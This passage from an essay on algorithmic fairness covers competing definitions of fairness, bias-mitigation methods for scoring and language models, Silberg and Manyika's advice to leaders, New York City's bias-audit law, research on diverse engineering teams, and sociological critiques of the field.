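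An example from de Raaij supports using a single threshold. A bank has perfectly accurate scores and lends to anyone with at least a 75 percent chance of repaying. In one group, people's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and in the other between 50 and 100. The bank turns away 56 percent of the people in the first group who would have repaid, but only 41 percent of those in the second. Yet it makes the same decision for any two people with the same chance of repaying. To equalize these error rates, it might have to lend to someone with a 70 percent chance and refuse someone from the other group with a 76 percent chance.

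The example assumes that the scores are accurate. If they understate one group's chances of repaying, as the hospitals' cost-based scores understated Black patients' needs, a score of 70 in that group may really mean 75, and a lower cutoff corrects the error. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that a lender can check, but only if its repayment records are sound. Correcting the scores directly, where possible, is probably better than compensating with a different cutoff.

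Silberg and Manyika also cite a 2018 paper by Lydia Liu and colleagues, which showed that a fairness constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. To approve equal shares of two groups, a bank starts lending to people in the poorer group who have a 60 percent chance of repaying. On average their scores change by 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150, a loss of 15 points. The bank has met the constraint this year, but these borrowers will find it harder to get a loan next year. Borrowers with an 80 percent chance of repaying would gain 30 points on average, so the constraint can help if the bank had been too cautious to lend to them.

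### Building a definition into a model

Silberg and Manyika survey three ways to make a model meet a chosen definition of fairness. Developers can change the data, constrain the training, or adjust the finished model's outputs.

Reweighing is one way to change the data. Suppose a company hired 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, an overall rate of 45 percent. The developer counts each hired woman as 1.5 people and each hired man as 0.75, and adjusts the weights of the rejected applicants so that both groups have a hiring rate of 45 percent. A model trained on the weighted data is then less likely to mark applicants down for signs that they are women. Reweighing makes sense if the original gap came from prejudice, but the developer can't tell from the records whether it did.

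To constrain the training, a developer can change what the procedure tries to minimize:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values put more weight on narrowing the gap, even if predictions get worse.

Feng and Shah's programs for remedying bias in image search reorder the images a search engine returns, without changing the engine itself. This works even on a system that nobody can retrain, but someone still has to answer Crawford's question and choose a target.

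Most of these methods also require knowing who belongs to which group. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) proposes two more fixes for image search. Both the fixes and the measurements need a gender label for every image, and these labels are hard to get without intruding on people's privacy.

Harvard Business Review singles out another technique, counterfactual fairness, as promising. It requires a model to make the same decision about a person as it would have made if that person's race or sex had been different. The developer has to work out what the rest of the person's record would have looked like, because a woman who had been born a man might also have studied different subjects or had a different career. To do this, the developer draws a diagram of what causes what and estimates the strength of each link from data.

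Silvia Chiappa's path-specific version allows some of those links to be fair. Suppose one university department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, and neither considers sex. If 80 percent of men apply to the easier department and 80 percent of women to the harder one, the university admits 52 percent of men and 28 percent of women. Under ordinary counterfactual fairness, this gap would be unfair, because sex affects the choice of department and the department affects the chance of admission. With Chiappa's method, the developer can mark that path as fair and remove only the direct influence of sex on each department's decisions.

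People can disagree about whether the path is fair. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from certain subjects might mark it as unfair and get a different model from the same data. The method is valuable because it makes developers state such judgments openly, but they still have to make them themselves. They also have to trust the diagram, and nobody can observe how an applicant would have fared if their sex had been different.

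### What carries over to language models

FairLangProc's *Algorithms* describes a toolkit that sorts fixes for language models into similar stages. One fix, counterfactual data augmentation, changes the training data by swapping words that carry demographic information, as FairLangProc's *Pre-processing* explains. For example, a developer might add "he is a nurse" to text that contains "she is a nurse". Developers can also use penalties when training language models. But a company that rents a language model from its developer usually can't retrain it from scratch, so these methods mainly help the model's developer.

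The toolkit also includes methods that change a model's behavior without further training. One is Karvonen and Marks's 2025 technique of neutralizing the internal patterns for race and sex, and their results are the best reason to think that this approach can work in hiring. Their test with matched résumés is a simple form of counterfactual fairness that leaves out everything else in a résumé that race or sex might have influenced. Chiappa's method would probably be harder to apply to plain-text résumés, which have no fixed list of variables to put in a diagram.

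Adjusting thresholds still works if a language model gives each applicant a score. It makes no sense for open-ended writing or pictures, which have no correct answer and so no false positive rate. *Bias in AI systems*, a review of the field by Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), describes stereotyping in such models as a shift away from a standard that someone has specified from outside. A developer whose model draws chief executives therefore has to decide how many should be women, as Google did.

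### Will there ever be one definition?

Silberg and Manyika predicted that a single, universal definition of fairness would probably never be possible, and so far they have been right. De Raaij writes that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions over the past decade without converging on one, and contrasts this with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data that has broad support. Ahmad and colleagues suggest calling a system biased if any widely accepted measure shows a gap between groups. Because of the impossibility theorems, almost every imperfect model would count as biased under that rule wherever base rates differ, so the rule would be little help in choosing between models.

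The theorems show that several definitions can't all hold at once, but this doesn't prove the prediction, because one definition could still be correct and the others mistaken. A better reason to expect continued disagreement is that people disagree about fairness in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term "algorithmic fairness" has no special moral meaning of its own, so there is little reason to expect people to agree about fairness in algorithms first.

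Silberg and Manyika relied on a list of 21 definitions of fairness by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, to show how many there were. Narayanan has since come to doubt the whole approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution and the people it judges, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair.

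Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been using it to help decide which people to jail for crimes they had not yet committed, and equal error rates would not make that just. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

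A tool can also pass a fairness test without being any good. Journalists found that one video-interview program gave the same candidate a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan argues that such a program would demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if it treated every racial group alike.

Narayanan's deeper objection is to building values into a model in advance. A developer who imposes a fairness constraint has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equality. Drawing on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, Narayanan argues that officials don't know their values in that form and discover them by choosing between actual policies. Some of the choices are also political. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery.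 Narayanan thinks democratic debate should settle how far a company should go to make up for a country's history, and scholars can produce a definition of fairness to fit almost any answer.

*Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* makes a related complaint about work that includes Narayanan's original list. It objects that researchers promise to say what unfairness is but then present statistics instead, so that "math creates ethics".

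Narayanan argues persuasively that equal error rates are not enough, but "category error" seems too strong. The Amazon example itself begins with a statistical comparison between groups, and a similar comparison exposed the fault in the hospitals' algorithm and led to a way to fix it. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can help diagnose problems but objects to treating them as constraints. Liu and colleagues' result justifies caution about constraints, but not ruling them out. In the New York bail simulation, a constraint reduced the racial disparity with little loss elsewhere. Narayanan replies that the simulation doesn't settle how risky a defendant must be before a court should jail anyone.

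## What did the paper advise leaders to do, and what came of it?

Narayanan would leave the hardest choices about fairness to democratic debate. Silberg and Manyika addressed their advice mainly to people who build AI systems or run organizations that use them. In the McKinsey Global Institute's web version, the six proposals come to this:

1. Know where AI could correct bias and where it could make bias worse. Warning signs include skewed data and earlier biased systems in the same field.
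2. Set up ways to test systems for bias and reduce it, such as more careful sampling, internal "red teams" who look for faults, and outside auditors.
3. Discuss bias in human decisions on the basis of facts.
4. Work out how people and machines should share decisions, including which ones a machine may make alone. A system that shows how confident it is can help a person decide how much weight to give it.
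5. Spend more on research into bias, involve ethicists and social scientists, and give researchers more data while respecting privacy.
6. Make the AI field more diverse by gender, race, geography, class and disability, mostly through education and access to tools.

Harvard Business Review is more specific about where to start, referring executives to the AI Now Institute, the Partnership on AI and the Alan Turing Institute for research, and to Google and IBM for guidance and software.

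Few people would object to these proposals, partly because they require little of companies. They include no targets or deadlines, and a company could claim to have followed most of them after a few meetings.

### Treating a biased model as evidence

Silberg and Manyika's most distinctive advice is that an organization that finds bias in a model should examine the human decisions the model learned from, in addition to the usual response of repairing or dropping it. Under this advice, a company that drops a biased hiring model, as Amazon did, should also examine its past hiring decisions.

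"Tackling bias in AI (and in humans)" points out that people rarely check directly whether a human decision was fair. They accept a result because the procedure seemed fair or the group that decided included a range of viewpoints. A model allows a more direct check. Suppose a company trains one on ten years of its managers' promotion decisions. It enters the same employee's record twice, changing only the sex, and the predicted chance of promotion falls from 20 percent for a man to 12 percent for a woman. The model probably learned that gap from the managers' decisions. The company could then find out which departments produced the gap and have managers agree on criteria before they see any names.

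The result is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that managers were biased, because they may have considered something the records leave out, such as willingness to move abroad. The reasoning also applies only when a model was trained on the organization's own decisions. The hospitals' algorithm was trained on the cost of care, so its bias did not show that hospital staff had been choosing patients unfairly.

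### What the proposals leave out

None of the six proposals mentions legal duties, although the web version says elsewhere that lending less to older people may be illegal. The proposals also include nothing to help people whom a biased system has already harmed. An applicant wrongly turned down for a job, for example, would need to know that software had been involved and then have some way to challenge the decision or get compensation.

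The web version raises the question of who decides when a system is fair enough to release. It states that the decision takes human judgment, informed by law, ethics and the social sciences, but doesn't specify whose. In practice, the decision would fall to the company selling or using the system, which has a financial interest in the outcome.

The law fills some of these gaps. American law against employment discrimination applies whether or not an employer uses software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 settlement with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as the first over bias in a hiring algorithm, which had automatically rejected older applicants. But in April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another whether or not anyone intended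 it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses and requires developers of such systems to check their data for bias. The Act's requirements take effect in stages.

### Audits in New York

New York City has gone furthest in turning the advice about outside auditors into law. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and first enforced in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is a test of the idea, but it grew out of the city's own attempts to make its algorithms more open, not out of Silberg and Manyika's paper.

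Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate of 40 percent, divided by the men's 50 percent, gives a ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

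Like demographic parity, the ratio doesn't reveal whether the tool picked the right people from either group.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell from these low numbers how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores the most weight would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law, that the law didn't apply or that the employer uses no such tool.

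Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of the individual ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 56 percent.

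The published ratios are less reliable than they look. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to the group in question:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

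Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. In the real audits that reported the necessary numbers, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent.

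The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real cases. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits could not show how a tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

The city did little to correct this. The state comptroller's office reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the right agency. The agency has since agreed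 to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Employers also have good reason not to look for bias. Wright and colleagues estimate that ignoring the law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and no federal rule protects employers that disclose. Silberg and Manyika's advice to investigate human bias carries the same risk, because a company that documents its managers' prejudice also creates evidence against itself. They ask leaders to be candid but don't discuss this risk.

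Audits can still work. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the hospital algorithm was an audit, and it led to a repair that removed most of the disparity. The researchers had individual patients' records and an independent measure of how sick people were. Auditors in New York often lack both the vendor's training data and a record of who would have been good at the job. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

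### Do diverse teams build fairer models?

Silberg and Manyika write that a more diverse AI field would be better at anticipating and spotting bias. This is a little awkward, since they had just questioned the habit of considering a decision fair because of who made it.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the idea directly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's math test scores from the kind of facts found on a job application. Most of the engineers did this as graded homework for a university course, and 60 were freelancers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers also had the programs assess pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

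They assigned the engineers at random to one of four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None |
| Sample without the skew | None |
| Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples |

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs than other engineers. Nor did they find evidence that engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers did so. Better data made the most difference. About a third of that benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data.

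Averaging men's and women's predictions did improve accuracy, even though neither sex was better alone. Two men's programs tended to make errors in the same direction, while a man's and a woman's errors were less alike. If two programs both overestimate someone's score by 10 points, so does their average, but if one is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, the average is exactly right. A company gets this benefit of diversity only if people build separate models and someone combines them, so hiring a mixed team to write one program together might not produce it.

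The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a woman or a minority engineer will automatically write fairer code. It is weaker evidence about racial diversity, because only about 20 of the engineers, or 5 percent, were Black or Latino. It also left out some ways diversity might matter most. The researchers had already chosen what to predict and which data to use, so no engineer could object that the target was wrong or that the product should not exist. For the same reason, the finding that biased data caused most of the bias can't settle the wider argument about data and algorithms.

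The results for the other two groups bear on the advice to test for and reduce bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't understand it and wrote worse programs than those who had received only the reminder. A company that circulates good guidance and assumes the problem is solved may therefore do worse than one that sends only a short reminder.

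### Did companies take the advice?

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020) reported that in McKinsey's annual AI survey, the share of respondents who considered fairness a relevant risk for their company fell from 26 percent in 2019, the year of the paper, to 24 percent in 2020. The share whose companies were working to reduce that risk was presumably smaller, since few companies spend money on risks they consider irrelevant. Cybersecurity was the only risk that most respondents said their companies were working on. Efforts to reduce ten kinds of AI risk had grown by an average of only 3 percent, and Roger Burkhardt, a McKinsey partner, called the results on risk concerning.

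The two-point fall is too small to mean much, and a company that uses AI only to schedule maintenance might be right to ignore fairness. Still, three-quarters of respondents did not see fairness as their problem a year after McKinsey's own research arm had urged leaders to act. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), half of respondents said that AI helped them make better decisions, but they were judging their own decisions, and better decisions are not necessarily fairer.

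### Who used the paper?

The paper and its web version have served mostly as an introduction to the subject. McKinsey placed the web version seventh in *At #1* (2019), a list of articles it sent to readers in December 2019. We Count, a Canadian site about inclusive design, lists the web version as a learning resource of intermediate difficulty. Neither listing is evidence that any organization changed its practices.

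Srinivasan and Chander (2021) describe the medical school case in the introduction to *Biases in AI Systems*, a survey for software developers. They cite the 1988 British Medical Journal editorial, not Silberg and Manyika, but their account shares 16 consecutive words with the one in the Harvard Business Review article. They may have taken the wording from there, or both accounts may draw on another source. Srinivasan and Chander left out the school's higher share of non-European students, and so avoided the faulty comparison that Silberg and Manyika drew from it.

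The most substantial use of the paper is by a critic, Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) cites the full paper three times: as one of several works that describe social science as valuable, as an example of work on correcting "societal bias", and for its definition of bias. Zajko objects that researchers who correct for societal bias usually leave its causes to others. In the title, "conservative" refers to any approach that leaves the existing social order in place, not to party politics.

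Zajko distinguishes two meanings of bias. A biased result may be inaccurate, and better data or a better model can fix that. Or it may be accurate but undesirable, as when an image search returns mostly men for a job that mostly men do. Calling the second kind "bias" shows that someone dislikes the result, but not what they want instead. Zajko adds that predatory lenders could target everyone equally in a world free of bias.

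The same problem arises with equal opportunity. An employer can give equally qualified candidates an equal chance without asking why some groups tend to be better qualified. In American mortgage lending, most of the racial gap in rejections comes from differences in credit scores and debts that arose before anyone applied, so treating equally qualified applicants equally could leave most of the gap in place.

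Silberg and Manyika write that statistics cannot capture the social setting of a system, and they want organizations to change the human practices behind a biased model. But they bring up the social setting mainly to argue that people should supervise AI, and the only causes they address are the organization's own decisions. Their advice would help a bank whose model marks down applicants from a poor neighborhood because its loan officers did, but it has little to offer if those applicants really are less able to repay because wages there are low.

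Zajko proposes instead that people decide what kind of society they want and design systems to help bring it about, which sometimes means removing automated decisions from a process. That is reasonable to ask of a government, but it gives much less guidance to a manager choosing résumé software. The manager can't reform the schools, but can drop a degree requirement that the job doesn't need.
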